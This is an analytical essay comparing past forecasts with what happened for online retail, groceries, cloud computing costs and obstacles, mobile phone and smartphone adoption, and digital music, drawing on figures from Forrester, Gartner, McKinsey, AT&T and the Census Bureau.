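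Forrester also seems to have been right that shoppers would get over their fears. In 2003 it expected nearly 5 million more households to start shopping online each year, reaching 63 million in 2008. That implies about 38 million in 2003, close to the 40 million it had forecast. Spending per household came to about $2,500 a year, against a forecast of $2,700. Fewer than 9 million households were buying online in 1998, so a forecaster who assumed the rest would stay too worried to start would have been much further off.

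The firms made their largest errors as they raised their forecasts during the boom. By August 2000 Forrester expected $143.8 billion for 2003, 50 per cent above its own eventual count. A few months later it expected $154 billion, which was 61 per cent above. Jupiter's forecast of $86.3 billion was 54 per cent above the Census figure.

By then, Forrester had underestimated online shopping twice, and sales were still growing very quickly. It described a "retail growth spiral" in which more shoppers attracted more shops, which attracted more shoppers. The process was real, but knowing about it doesn't help predict when growth will slow, which is also the difficulty with fitting a curve to early data. Patel warned in August 2000 that the marketing money behind the recent growth might dry up. Later that year, in Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales*,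 one of its analysts acknowledged that dot-com retailers had been "dropping like flies". Forrester still raised its forecasts, predicting sales of $269 billion for 2005. When that year came, it expected only $172 billion.

At least one forecast was too low. In November 1998 the research firm eMarketer predicted online retail sales of $35.3 billion worldwide in 2002 (Cox 1998, *Report Forecasts 784% Increase in Online Shopping Revenues*). The U.S. Census Bureau counted $44 billion in 2002 in the United States alone. Henry and colleagues found in mid-1999 that forecasts for 2002 ranged from $40 billion to $80 billion, so the outcome fell near the bottom of the range. The forecasts of the 1990s reversed the order in Amara's law, with underestimates first and overestimates afterwards.

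### After the crash

The collapse of many internet companies in 2000 and 2001 made forecasters more careful, but their figures mostly stayed too high. ClickZ's *E-Commerce Trudges Through Current Slowdown* reported that in 2001 Jupiter cut its forecast of online sales in 2005 from $118 billion to $104 billion and expected $130 billion in 2006. Online sales in the first quarter of 2005 were $19.8 billion, according to Census figures in MediaPost's *Just An Online Minute... Online Sales* (2005). With growth over the next three quarters, the year's total was probably between $85 billion and $90 billion, so even the reduced forecast was around a fifth too high. The 2006 forecast was also too high, because online sales averaged 2.9 per cent of retail that year, and $130 billion would have required total retail sales of about $4.5 trillion, up from $3.3 trillion in 2003.

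In 2003 Forrester forecast that online sales would reach $229.9 billion in 2008, or 10 per cent of retail. The Census Bureau put the share at 3.6 per cent in every quarter of that year, so the percentage was almost three times too high, but the dollar forecast may have been nearly right. The $229.9 billion included travel, which Forrester later expected to grow from $63 billion in 2005 to $119 billion in 2010. Steady growth between those figures would put travel at about $92 billion in 2008, leaving $138 billion for everything else. That is 3.6 per cent of $3.8 trillion, a plausible total for American retail that year.

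Forrester's 2005 forecast for 2010 was less accurate. It predicted online retail sales of $210 billion, excluding travel. Census figures put e-commerce at between 4.2 and 4.6 per cent of retail sales in 2010, so reaching $210 billion would have required total retail sales of about $4.7 trillion, which the country reached only around 2015. The recession that began in late 2007 probably explains part of the shortfall.

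By 2015 the error had changed direction, and Forrester's forecast for 2019 was too low. Forrester estimated online sales of $334 billion for 2015 and forecast $480 billion for 2019, according to APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester*. Figures in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *New Insights on Retail E-Commerce* imply a Census total of about $339 billion for 2015, so by then Forrester's definition was close to the official one. Online sales rose from 7.2 per cent of retail in 2015 to 10.5 per cent in 2019, according to ITIF's *E-Commerce Leapt From 10.5 Percent of Retail Sales to 14.6 Percent* (2022). Even if total retail sales had not grown, online sales in 2019 would have been about $494 billion. If retail grew by 3 per cent a year, they were about $556 billion and the forecast was 14 per cent too low.

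Forrester expected some frictions to ease, with furniture and car parts catching up as shoppers grew more comfortable buying them online. Its forecast implied that online sales would grow by 9.5 per cent a year, but the online share began rising faster, from about half a percentage point a year between 2010 and 2015 to about 0.8 points a year afterwards. Forrester may simply have expected growth to slow because the market was already twenty years old.

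The pandemic then caused a jump in online shopping that no forecaster in 2015 could reasonably have predicted. The online share rose from 11.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2020 to 16.3 per cent in the second, when visiting a shop had become harder than ordering online. As shops reopened, the share fell to 14.2 per cent by mid-2022, and it did not reach 16.3 per cent again until the second quarter of 2025. Many people who had tried online shopping evidently preferred to return to shops for at least some purchases.

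In August 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) put the online share of U.S. retail sales at 17.1 per cent for the second quarter. Nordqvist's *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (2026) gives the bureau's next figure as 17.9 per cent. Most of that apparent rise comes from a revision of the whole series between the two releases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026) reports that online sales grew by only 1.6 per cent from the revised second-quarter figure. About 82 per cent of American retail spending still happens offline, so Stoll was right to mock the promise that stores would become obsolete.

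### Groceries

Delivering food was a much harder problem to solve than taking payment. Around the end of 1998, Forrester forecast online grocery sales of $10.8 billion for 2003. Internet News' *Online Grocery Sales $10.8 Billion in 2003* lists the frictions Forrester expected to hold the market back, including limited delivery areas, delivery and membership fees, and a small target audience. Full-service grocers such as Peapod also had to deliver fresh and frozen food, and were struggling to do so profitably. Forrester's analyst, Maria LaTour Kadison, expected groceries to remain "a tiny market" for the next five years.

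Kadison was right about the frictions, but the forecast was still too high. In August 2003 Forrester put that year's online sales of food and drink at $3.7 billion, about a third of the earlier figure. The two categories may not match, since the 1998 forecast may have included household goods. But the gap is large, and it is evidence against the idea that forecasters err mainly by giving frictions too much weight. If Forrester's $108 billion forecast for all online sales included the grocery forecast, the grocery error accounts for more than half of the $12 billion by which the total was too high.

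Encrypted card payment was in use within a year of Stoll's column. Eight years after the column, online grocery sales were still less than 1 per cent of American food shops' 1998 sales, and the online grocer Webvan had gone bankrupt. Even so, Forrester expected food and drink to grow faster than any other online category from 2003, reaching $17.4 billion by 2008 as the supermarket chain Safeway extended its service and Peapod and FreshDirect made progress. That would have been only about 4 per cent of the food shops' 1998 sales.

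## Which of cloud computing's early obstacles lasted?

Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage or software from a provider's data centres over the internet instead of owning the machines. Customers pay for what they use and can add or drop capacity within minutes.

Stoll listed the obstacles to online shopping to argue against it, whereas Armbrust, Fox and colleagues (2009) expected cloud computing to succeed. *Above the Clouds* ranked ten obstacles to its growth and suggested a remedy for each. They wrote in February 2009, before anyone could know which obstacles would matter, and predicted that providers would overcome them in the long run. Their laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, had funding from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so they had some reason for optimism.

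### The ten obstacles in 2026

Armbrust and colleagues ranked outages, lock-in and confidentiality as the technical problems most likely to stop firms from adopting the cloud at all, and all three still exist.

Lock-in arises because each provider has its own interfaces, so customers cannot easily move their data and programs elsewhere. Armbrust and colleagues hoped providers would standardise. *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the hosting company Leaseweb in which only 11 per cent of organisations could move critical work away from their largest provider within three weeks. About 55 per cent would need more than three months or could not move at all.

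Those figures also matter for outages. The Berkeley group's remedy was to use several providers, so that no one company would be a single point of failure, but most firms evidently have no second provider ready to take over. Lo (2026), in *Futurum Research study*, reports that 97 per cent of corporate IT teams could not survive a cut-off from their cloud provider. Leaseweb and Lo's employer, Red Hat, both sell alternatives to relying on one big provider, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. Outages continue. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging services for much of a day, longer than any of the 2008 outages that worried the Berkeley group. Customers may put up with this because their own systems would be no better. Armbrust and colleagues remarked that even in 2008 few firms' own systems were as reliable as the cloud.

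Moving data was slow and expensive. At 20 megabits per second, sending ten terabytes from Berkeley to Amazon would have taken more than 45 days and cost $1,000 in fees. Shipping ten disks overnight would have cost about $400. Amazon was already selling a disk-shipping service when the report's journal version, *A View of Cloud Computing*, came out in 2010. Fees for taking data out have lasted, and Bradshaw (2026), in *Cloud Repatriation*, lists them among the charges behind firms' growing cloud bills. Google waived them for departing customers in January 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft followed in March. But customers who stay and regularly move data between providers generally still pay.

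The Berkeley group had repeatedly heard firms say that their sensitive data would "never be in the cloud". It expected encryption and a choice of storage location to answer most of these worries, but noted that a European customer might fear American law. That concern has since grown into a debate about "digital sovereignty". Even so, Western European firms do not seem to be leaving public clouds faster than North American ones. Netzwoche's *Die Public Cloud ist noch lange nicht am Ende* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 cloud developers by the consultancy SlashData. In Western Europe, 28 per cent said their firm had moved work from a public cloud to a private one, against 31 per cent in North America.

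In the table, "tolerated" means that the problem remains and most customers went ahead anyway.

| Obstacle | By 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerated | Long outages continue, and few firms could switch provider quickly |
| Data lock-in | Tolerated | 55% need over three months to leave, or cannot |
| Confidentiality and auditability | Tolerated by most; still binding for some data | Sovereignty remains a reason to move work out, but Europeans do so no more than Americans |
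| Data transfer | Worked around; charges tolerated | Disk shipping since about 2010; fee waivers mainly for customers who leave |
| Unpredictable performance | Worked around | Amazon has rented machines with fast flash storage since 2012 |
| Scalable storage | Mostly removed | Amazon's DynamoDB database, released in 2012, grows with demand |
| Bugs in large distributed systems | Tolerated | A timing bug in the software behind DynamoDB caused the October 2025 outage |
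| Scaling quickly | Removed | Amazon released automatic scaling in May 2009 |
| Shared reputation | Worked around | Amazon has sold a managed email service since 2011, close to the remedy the group proposed |
| Software licensing | Worked around | Microsoft and IBM software was available by the hour by 2010 |

The evidence is weaker for performance, storage, scaling and reputation, where it consists mainly of products designed to fix the problem. The existence of a product does not prove that customers stopped having the problem. Firms still give performance, for instance, as one reason for moving work back from the cloud.

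None of the ten obstacles stopped the cloud from growing, but spending might have been even higher without them.

### McKinsey's price comparison

The Berkeley list leaves out price. Armbrust and colleagues cited estimates that very large data centres paid between a fifth and a seventh of what medium-sized ones paid for hardware, network capacity and power, so they expected the cloud to be cheap.

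Two months later the consulting firm McKinsey reached the opposite conclusion for large companies. According to Rough Type's *The big company and the cloud*, a post by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, McKinsey estimated that a large company would pay $366 per processor per month on Amazon and $150 in its own data centre. The comparison depended on several assumptions:

- The figures came from a single anonymous client, which would move everything at once.
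- Amazon's prices stood for the whole market. pbokelly (2009), in *When Cloud Computing Doesn’t Make Sense*, quotes a *New York Times* explanation that Amazon's service was the best known and that it published its costs.
- Moving would cut IT labour costs by only 10 to 15 per cent.
- A typical corporate data centre used 10 per cent of its capacity, according to Data Center Knowledge (2009), and McKinsey thought firms could raise this a good deal by running several virtual machines on each server.

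Critics attacked all of them. The most important objection was that an owned server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while a customer can switch off a rented one and stop paying for it. On McKinsey's figures, Amazon cost 2.44 times as much per processor as owning (366 / 150), so renting is cheaper if a firm's peak demand is more than 2.44 times its average and it rents only what it needs at each moment.

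A firm that needs 100 processors on average and 500 at its peak would pay $75,000 a month to own enough for the peak (500 × $150), but $36,600 to rent (100 × $366). If the peak is only 170, owning costs $25,500 and is cheaper. The Berkeley group's example of a website that is busy at noon and quiet at midnight peaks at about 1.7 times its average, so owning would have been cheaper there at McKinsey's prices. The group added, however, that many services have peaks two to ten times their average.

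Weinman (2009), in *McKinsey Cloud Report's Popularity Disproves Its Own Analysis*, made the same argument with data from the Uptime Institute, which had hosted the McKinsey study's launch. The institute's web traffic rose about fivefold when the study came out.

James Hamilton, an Amazon engineer, accepted that servers were only about 10 per cent busy. In Perspectives' *McKinsey Speculates that Cloud Computing May Be More Expensive than Internal IT*, Hamilton noted that even the 35 per cent McKinsey thought possible would leave two-thirds of the capacity idle. Hamilton also doubted the labour figures, in which the client's IT staff fell from 1,704 to 1,448, because both numbers included people such as desktop support workers, whom a move to the cloud would hardly affect.

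In CloudPundit's *McKinsey on cloud computing*, a Gartner analyst objected that McKinsey had reduced the cloud to Amazon and that Gartner's records of thousands of businesses showed much higher in-house costs. But the analyst had also found that organisations with a lot of computing would save little by moving to the cloud, which partly supports McKinsey. Reuven Cohen's complaint that McKinsey had neglected Amazon's discount for reserving machines, quoted in Miller's (2009) *Roundup*, looks mistaken, because Data Center Knowledge reported McKinsey's view that Amazon could compete only where customers paid in advance for servers running Linux, a free operating system.

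Others expected prices to fall. inchpebbles' *McKinsey slams Cloud Computing for large companies* (2009) quotes TechCrunch's criticism that McKinsey had understated future price cuts. For its heaviest users, Amazon had already cut storage prices by 20 per cent and network charges by up to half in two and a half years. But owned hardware was getting cheaper too. Armbrust and colleagues calculated that a dollar bought 16 times as much processing in 2008 as in 2003. For a firm with steady demand, Amazon's price would have had to fall by 59 per cent relative to the in-house cost to match it.

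McKinsey described 2009 prices. Carr thought the study's numbers were skewed, but he agreed that the biggest companies would not close their data centres in the next few years. Anyone who read the study as a forecast for 2020 would have had to add their own assumption that the frictions would stay constant.

McKinsey also listed security, reliability and organisational upheaval as hurdles. Bray (2009), in *Cloud or not*, did not dispute the list but replied that corporate IT departments had raised nearly the same objections to personal computers, and that workers who wanted the machines had gone around the department. This describes well how people come to tolerate a friction. Bray's other examples, Unix, the internet and relational databases, all succeeded, so they are as one-sided as Rosenberg's cases.

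### Market forecasts and what happened

Early estimates of the cloud market differed mostly because firms counted different things. Barney (2010) noted that the research firm IDC put cloud spending in 2009 at about $17 billion, while Gartner put it at $56.3 billion. According to Channel Insider, online advertising made up 60 per cent of Gartner's total. Without it, Gartner's figure comes to about $22.5 billion, not far from IDC's.

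The table compares forecasts with Gartner's later counts, which include advertising only where the forecast did.

| Forecast | Target year | Amount | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, 2008, with advertising | 2011 | $160bn | under $111bn | at least 44% too high |
| Gartner, 2009, with advertising | 2013 | $150.1bn | $131bn | 15% too high |
| Gartner, 2010, with advertising | 2014 | $148.8bn | about $156bn | about 5% too low |
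| Forrester, 2011, online software | 2016 | $92.8bn | $48.2bn | 92% too high |
| Forrester, 2011, all public cloud | 2020 | under $166bn | $257.9bn | at least 36% too low |

The forecast from the investment bank Merrill Lynch missed by the most. Microsoft's *Cloud Computing and Middleware Market Size* quotes it as $95 billion for business and office software plus $65 billion for advertising by 2011. Mission Critical's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion* gives Gartner's total for 2012 as only $111 billion. The bank had called its number a "market opportunity", which may have meant something looser than revenue. Some people doubted the number at once, including Martin Schneider of the software company SugarCRM, who told CRM Buyer's *Sizing Up the Cloud* that it was too early to put numbers on the industry.

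Gartner's forecast was close. Its figure for 2013 was an estimate from early that year, and the 2014 figure in the table assumes steady growth between its totals for 2012 and 2016. Gartner (2010) expected revenue to more than double in four years, so it did not assume that the obstacles would stop the market from growing. Buyers did not assume this either. Datamation describes a Gartner survey in which only 3 per cent of chief information officers ran most of their systems in the cloud, a share expected to reach 46 per cent by 2015.

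Forrester's 2011 forecast, also in Datamation, was far too high for online software and too low for the market as a whole. It expected software to make up more than 80 per cent of the public cloud in 2020, leaving less than $33 billion for everything else. Gartner (2019) expected rented infrastructure alone to bring in $38.9 billion in 2019. The 36 per cent is rough, because the 2020 total, from Gartner (2020), is a mid-year forecast and may cover more kinds of service than Forrester's. But the Berkeley obstacles and McKinsey's prices were about infrastructure, which Forrester underestimated.

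Later forecasts were too low even over short periods. Gartner (2016) predicted $37.7 billion of online software revenue for that year, but Gartner (2017) put the result at $48.2 billion, "far greater" than expected. In April 2019 Gartner forecast $214.3 billion for the whole cloud market that year and later counted $242.7 billion. The cloud was well established by then, so doubts about its early obstacles probably don't explain the low forecasts, and some of the gap may come from better counting.

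### Spending now, and work moving back

Firms worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). This total leaves out most online software. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%; Amazon Still Increases its Share* gives a figure of $12 billion for the third quarter of 2017. Spending therefore rose fourteenfold in nine years, although ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026) attributes the latest growth to AI.

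Many firms are also moving work out of the public cloud. Bradshaw cites a Barclays survey from late 2024 in which 83 per cent of chief information officers planned to move at least some work back, up from 43 per cent in 2020. This doesn't show a net move away from the cloud, because a firm that takes back one database while moving ten other systems to the cloud would count. In IDC's figures, about 80 per cent of enterprises expected to bring back some computing or storage within a year, but only about 8 per cent were moving entire workloads. Bradshaw warns that companies selling alternatives to the public cloud circulate many of these numbers.

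In a SlashData survey, among developers whose firms had changed their infrastructure in the past year, 31 per cent reported moves from in-house systems to the public cloud, 28 per cent from the public cloud to a private one, and 24 per cent from the public cloud to the firm's own premises. One firm can appear in all three groups, and the survey did not measure how much work moved, so these figures do not show the net flow.

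Cost is the most common reason for moving back, cited by 54 per cent in IDC's figures, against 31 per cent for performance and 27 per cent for data sovereignty. This fits the arithmetic on idle machines, since a system that runs at the same level all day gains nothing from being able to switch machines off. Bradshaw gives the continuous running of AI models as a current example. McKinsey's point about price still seems to hold for steady work at large firms, even though those firms now use the cloud heavily for other things.

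Some firms would move more workloads if they could. Hale (2026), in *Half of businesses run workloads in the wrong place*, attributes much of the mismatch to the difficulty of changing. The Berkeley group worried that lock-in would keep customers away from the cloud, but lock-in may also have raised the spending figures by keeping firms paying when they would rather leave.

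## Why were forecasts for mobile phones and smartphones so far off?

In the early 1980s someone working for AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, estimated that about 900,000 Americans would have mobile phones in 2000. The actual number was more than 109 million (Stapp, 2020, *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*), about 120 times the forecast. The country passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987, thirteen years early.

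### Where the 900,000 came from

People who repeat this figure disagree about who produced it. Stapp credits a 1980 McKinsey report for AT&T. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in about 1994, credit AT&T's Bell Labs. Covell, in *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, describes projections that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the radio spectrum. All three accounts could be partly right, since AT&T could have filed a number that McKinsey or Bell Labs had prepared. They all trace the number to AT&T or its advisers, but none quotes the original document or gives its title, so the figure's exact origin is uncertain.

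In the most popular version, which *The Economist* printed in October 1999, McKinsey listed the faults of early phones and concluded that the market would be tiny. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (So What?, 2024) repeats the list (bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high cost) and applies the 900,000 figure to the whole world. The forecast would be a clear example of the constant-friction assumption if McKinsey expected those faults to last, but without the report we can't tell whether it did or whether someone added the list later to explain a famous mistake.

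AT&T handed its cellular licences to the regional telephone companies when it broke up in 1984, and the forecast is usually said to have persuaded it to leave the mobile business. Gregson, in *Breaking Ma Bell*, describes the explanations as industry "urban legend". Some people say AT&T believed the low forecasts, others that it gave up the licences to strengthen its position elsewhere, and others that it thought the government would not let it keep them. Charles Kennedy, one of AT&T's lawyers, recalled that nobody there thought cellular had a future, which fits the first explanation, but he did not mention any particular forecast.

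A better-documented estimate comes from Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, written with help from two people who had worked on AT&T's cellular projects. The book reports that when companies first applied for licences in 1982, the conventional estimate of the market was 2 per cent of the population. That was about 4.6 million people, five times the famous figure but still far too low. By 2000, nearly 40 per cent of Americans had a subscription.

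### Twenty years of low forecasts

Later forecasters had real sales figures and still guessed too low. According to RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008), Donald Porter of Telephone and Data Systems predicted in early 1984 that there would be more than 2 million subscribers by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time. Tech Monitor reported that around 1991 the telephone company GTE expected about 40 million by 2000. According to RCR Wireless' *15 years of cellular service shows what has changed and what hasn't* (1999), analysts joked in 1993 about the early forecasts, then published new ones that were also too low. The research firm EMCI came closest, predicting more than 60 million subscribers by 2000 (RCR Wireless, *60 million plus people will subscribe to cellular by 2000, EMCI predicts*).

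| Forecast | Target year | Predicted US subscribers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T figure, about 1980 | 2000 | 0.9m | 109m |
| Telephone and Data Systems, 1984 | 2000 | over 2m | 109m |
| GTE, about 1991 | 2000 | about 40m | 109m |
| Analysts, 1993 | 1997 | 25m | about 55m |
| EMCI, 1995 | 2000 | 80m | 109m |

The analysts' 25 million arrived by early 1995, according to the FCC, two years ahead of their date.

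Some of the error could come from fitting curves to early data, which tends to put the ceiling too low. But the ceiling itself seems to have been rising. Sheth and Sisodia report that growth slowed to 32 per cent in 1992 and then jumped to 46 per cent in 1993. On a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, the percentage growth rate can only fall. You would expect a rebound if cheaper phones were bringing in people who had not been potential customers before, although the end of a recession may also have contributed.

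Forecasts for the first few months were much better. Davis describes a survey of 27 local systems, which found 14 per cent more subscribers after six months than the operators had originally forecast. Some launches beat expectations by more. In Chicago, the first city with commercial service, the operator expected 7,000 to 10,000 customers in the first year and had 4,000 to 5,000 orders within a week, according to Gregson, in *Cellular licenses*. In Los Angeles, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported about 15,000 subscribers after six months, nearly twice the initial estimate. These cases show no sign of the early over-optimism that Amara's law describes.

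One forecast that assumed growth would continue was correct. In *The Continuing Expansion of World Wireless Subscribers* (1995), Shosteck projected 400 million to 800 million subscribers worldwide by the end of 2000, and the total was about 740 million. But the top of that range was twice the bottom, which made the forecast easier to get right.

### What the forecasts took as given

The 2 per cent estimate came from a trial that AT&T began in Chicago in 1979, with 2,000 customers. *Comments on Cellular Radio* (1981), a set of FCC papers, describes them as a small and carefully controlled group of businesses. A study of business customers can show how many businesses would pay business prices, but little about how many families might buy a phone at a tenth of the price. In 1988 businesses bought 71 per cent of the cellular phones sold in the United States. By 1994 personal customers slightly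 outnumbered business customers.

The FCC papers said that only businesses and wealthier people could afford the service at first, but that equipment would probably become cheaper and reach more and more people. Two commissioners added that the Chicago trial had already shown much more demand than expected. So in 1981 people in the industry could foresee that the main friction, high prices, would ease, even if they had no good way to estimate how many people would subscribe.

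The main limitations changed at very different speeds.

| Limitation | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a handheld phone | about $4,000 (1984) | under $100 for basic models, often free with a contract (1994) |
| Weight | almost 2 pounds (1983) | 3.1 ounces for Motorola's StarTAC (1996) |
| Talk time | about 30 minutes (1983) | still a complaint in the mid-1990s |
| Average monthly bill | $197 (1985) | about $70 (1994) |
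| Coverage | Chicago (October 1983) | all 734 licence areas (June 1992) |
| Spectrum | 40 MHz (1982) | 50 MHz (1986), then new auctions (1995) |

Engineering made the phones lighter and cheaper to build, but operators also sold them below cost and recovered the money through service contracts. Sheth and Sisodia note that this lowered the average bill by attracting many customers who spent little. The fall from $197 to $70 therefore overstates how much cheaper calls became. Competition on price was weak. The FCC allowed only two operators in each area, and in 1993 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that they charged almost the same in at least two-thirds of areas. In 1994 an average of 250 minutes of local calls still cost $82 a month, or 33 cents a minute, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *McCaw Cellular Is the Prize AT&T Has Been Striving For*.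 Prices fell much faster after the FCC auctioned spectrum to new competitors. Covell reports that price wars halved subscription rates between 1999 and 2002.

Mobile phones' battery life hardly improved in the first ten years. In the mid-1990s the columnist Wiener was still complaining about phones that ran down after barely 45 minutes of calls. But most early subscribers had phones that were fitted in their cars and ran on the car's battery, and later subscribers put up with frequent charging. The number of subscribers grew from zero to more than 25 million over this period, so short battery life can't have held adoption back very much.

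Limited access to radio spectrum delayed mobile phones more than any other friction, and the problem got worse before it eased. The older mobile telephone service used one powerful transmitter for a whole city, so each channel could carry only one call at a time. New Yorkers could wait years for a connection. A cellular system divides the city into small areas with weak transmitters, which lets calls a few miles apart share a channel. AT&T described such a system to the FCC in 1971, but commercial service began only in 1983, after more than a decade of disputes among broadcasters, radio companies and telephone companies. A forecaster who expected in 1971 that frictions would soon ease would therefore have been wrong. Meanwhile, the FCC had cut the planned allocation from 64 MHz for a single system to 20 MHz for each of two. AT&T estimated that this raised the cost per user from about $650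 to $1,600, not counting the phone.

### The investor who read the same forecast

In 1981 Craig McCaw, who ran a small family cable-television company near Seattle, found AT&T's projection of 900,000 subscribers in its FCC filings. He decided that cellular was a better business than cable and began collecting licences, which then cost about $4.50 per person in the area they covered. According to The Seattle Times' *Buying Binge* (1993), his company applied for six cities in the first round and won all of them. It then spent years buying licences from other holders, while people ridiculed its executives for overpaying.

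McCaw may not have needed to doubt AT&T's forecast. With about 232 million Americans and 900,000 subscribers split between two operators in each area, a licence would cost about $2,300 per eventual subscriber. That is about a year's bills at the 1985 average of $197 a month. Building the network would cost a good deal more, and most subscribers would not sign up for years, but the licences were not obviously overpriced even if the forecast was right. Covell also reports that McCaw used AT&T's data to project cash flows for bankers, who then accepted the licences as security for loans.

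By 1989 the price had reached $250 or more for each person covered. McCaw was heavily in debt, owing about $5.2 billion in long-term debt after it bought a rival that year (Gregson 2001, *McCaw's mark*). It was about to make its first profit when AT&T bought it for $11.5 billion in 1994. John Chapple, a McCaw executive, said that "even our expectations were conservative". McCaw's story shows that a sceptical forecast can make an opportunity cheap, but investors who bet against sceptics and lost money are less well known.

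### Smartphones after 2007

The smartphone forecasts of Gartner and IDC are easier to judge, because both firms published figures with dates and later reported the outcomes.

| Forecast | Target year | Predicted smartphone sales | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2009 | 2012 | 525m | 680m | 23% too low |
| Gartner, April 2011 | 2015 | 1,105m | 1,424m | 22% too low |
| IDC, June 2011 | 2015 | 982m | 1,433m | 31% too low |
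| IDC, May 2014 | 2018 | 1,800m | 1,405m | 28% too high |

These errors are far smaller than those for the first mobile phones. The forecasts covered only three or four years, and smartphones were replacing ordinary phones that over a billion people a year already bought. The error also changed direction. IDC's forecast was too high because by 2014 most people who were going to buy a smartphone soon already had one, and owners were keeping their phones longer.

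The same firms did much worse at predicting which smartphones people would buy. In 2009 Gartner expected Symbian, the software on most Nokia phones, to have 39 per cent of the market in 2012, and Google's Android 14.5 per cent. In 2012 Android got 66 per cent, and by the end of the year Symbian had almost disappeared. In 2011, after Nokia agreed to adopt Microsoft's Windows Phone, both firms expected it to reach about a fifth of the market by 2015. Its share was about 1 per cent in the last quarter of that year. These mistakes are weak evidence on whether forecasters exaggerate frictions, because Android took the sales that Symbian and Windows Phone lost. A firm could be badly wrong about each platform and nearly right about total smartphone sales.

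Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known mistake of this kind. In January 2007 he mocked the price of the new iPhone, $499 or more with a two-year contract, and said it would not appeal to business customers because it had no keyboard. In April he told *USA Today* that there was "no chance" of it winning a significant share of the market, and that Apple might get 2 or 3 per cent of all phones. By 2015 the iPhone had about 12 per cent. His doubts were about the iPhone rather than smartphones in general, since Microsoft sold smartphone software and he hoped to see it on most of the world's phones.

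The keyboard was an engineering problem. Apple's on-screen keyboard corrected typing errors automatically, and people got used to it. Ballmer had a point about business customers for a while, since sales of the BlackBerry, which had physical keys, grew until 2011. The first iPhone's slow connection was also an engineering problem, and Apple added faster 3G in July 2008. It opened the App Store that month, supplying a complement the first model had lacked.

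Price was different because Apple and the operators mainly changed how customers paid, not how much. Apple cut the $599 model to $399 in September 2007. In July 2008 the 3G model cost $199 with a contract, because AT&T now paid Apple part of the price. But AT&T also charged $10 a month more for data, so over two years customers paid $40 more in total than with the $399 phone. Sales still rose sharply. The faster network and launches in new countries explain some of the increase, but the large upfront payment had probably put many people off. Ballmer said in 2016 that Apple's important innovation was getting the price built into the monthly phone bill.

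In 2013 T-Mobile began replacing phone subsidies in the United States with instalments, so that customers could see the full price and pay it off over two years. Elsewhere, many people who could not get such contracts bought cheap Android phones, some of which cost less than $100 by 2015.

Battery life again mattered less than you might expect. Many ordinary phones ran for several days on one charge, while most smartphones needed charging every night. More than a billion people a year still bought smartphones.

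## How did forecasts for digital music, video and e-books turn out?

Unlike smartphone buyers, who could choose to put up with a battery that ran down every day, music buyers could not lawfully buy a song online until its record label agreed to sell it. As music, video and books became files that companies could send over the internet, analysts forecast how quickly people would give up discs, broadcasts and paper. Paid streaming now brings in more than half of the world's recorded-music revenue, and in May 2025, for the first time, Americans spent more of their television viewing time on streaming than on broadcast and cable combined. E-books bring in only about a tenth of American publishers' consumer-book revenue, far less than forecasters expected in the early 2010s.

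### Eleven years between the format and the shop

Engineers finished the technical work on MP3 in December 1991, according to *The mp3 History*, a timeline from Fraunhofer IIS, the German institute that led the work. The format needed less than 2 bits for each sound sample, compared with 16 on a CD, so it shrank a song to less than an eighth of its size. Listeners still lacked fast connections and portable players. A four-minute song at 128 kilobits per second took about 18 minutes to download over a 28.8-kilobit modem, and the first portable players went on sale only in 1998. In 2003, Apple opened its iTunes store, which sold songs from all five major labels for 99 cents each (Apple 2003).

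A legal music shop needed permission from the owners of the patents in the compression format and from the owners of the recordings. For patents, the usual solution is a *patent pool*, a single licence that covers the patents of several companies. Dolby ran one for AAC, the newer format that Apple chose. Boulton (2002), *Dolby's 'Air Apparent' Terms to MPEG-2 Audio*, reported that in March 2002 Dolby added Nokia's patents to those of AT&T, Fraunhofer and Sony. Radio World gives the licence fee for a consumer player as 12 to 50 cents per channel, or at most a dollar for stereo. Greenstein thinks these predictable terms helped make AAC a suitable basis for the iPod and iTunes. But patents were probably not the main obstacle, because Fraunhofer and its partner Thomson had offered a joint licence for MP3 since 1995.

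The labels took longer to persuade. In *Steve Jobs*, a 2003 *Rolling Stone* interview by Goodell, Apple's chief executive said that the talks took 18 months and that the labels threw Apple out at first. Even a label that agreed could not always offer its biggest stars, because their contracts gave them control over online sales, so Apple had to approach those artists one by one. The labels also backed subscription services such as Pressplay and MusicNet, which lacked much of the music people wanted. Jobs, who was selling a rival product, estimated that the existing services had about 50,000 subscribers in total.

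File sharing shows how much demand the legal market was missing. Goodell estimated that people swapped about 35 billion music files a year, while Apple had sold about 20 million songs since April. File sharers and Apple's customers used the same kinds of computers and internet connections. But the swapped files were free, so the comparison exaggerates how many people would have paid if the labels had licensed their music earlier.

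Music industry revenue fell for years before it recovered. American music sales, valued at retail prices, peaked in 1999 and were $14.3 billion in 2000. By 2011 they were $7.0 billion, less than half the peak, according to Friedlander's *News and Notes on 2011 RIAA Music Shipment Data*. Worldwide revenue was lowest in 2014, at $13.1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026*.

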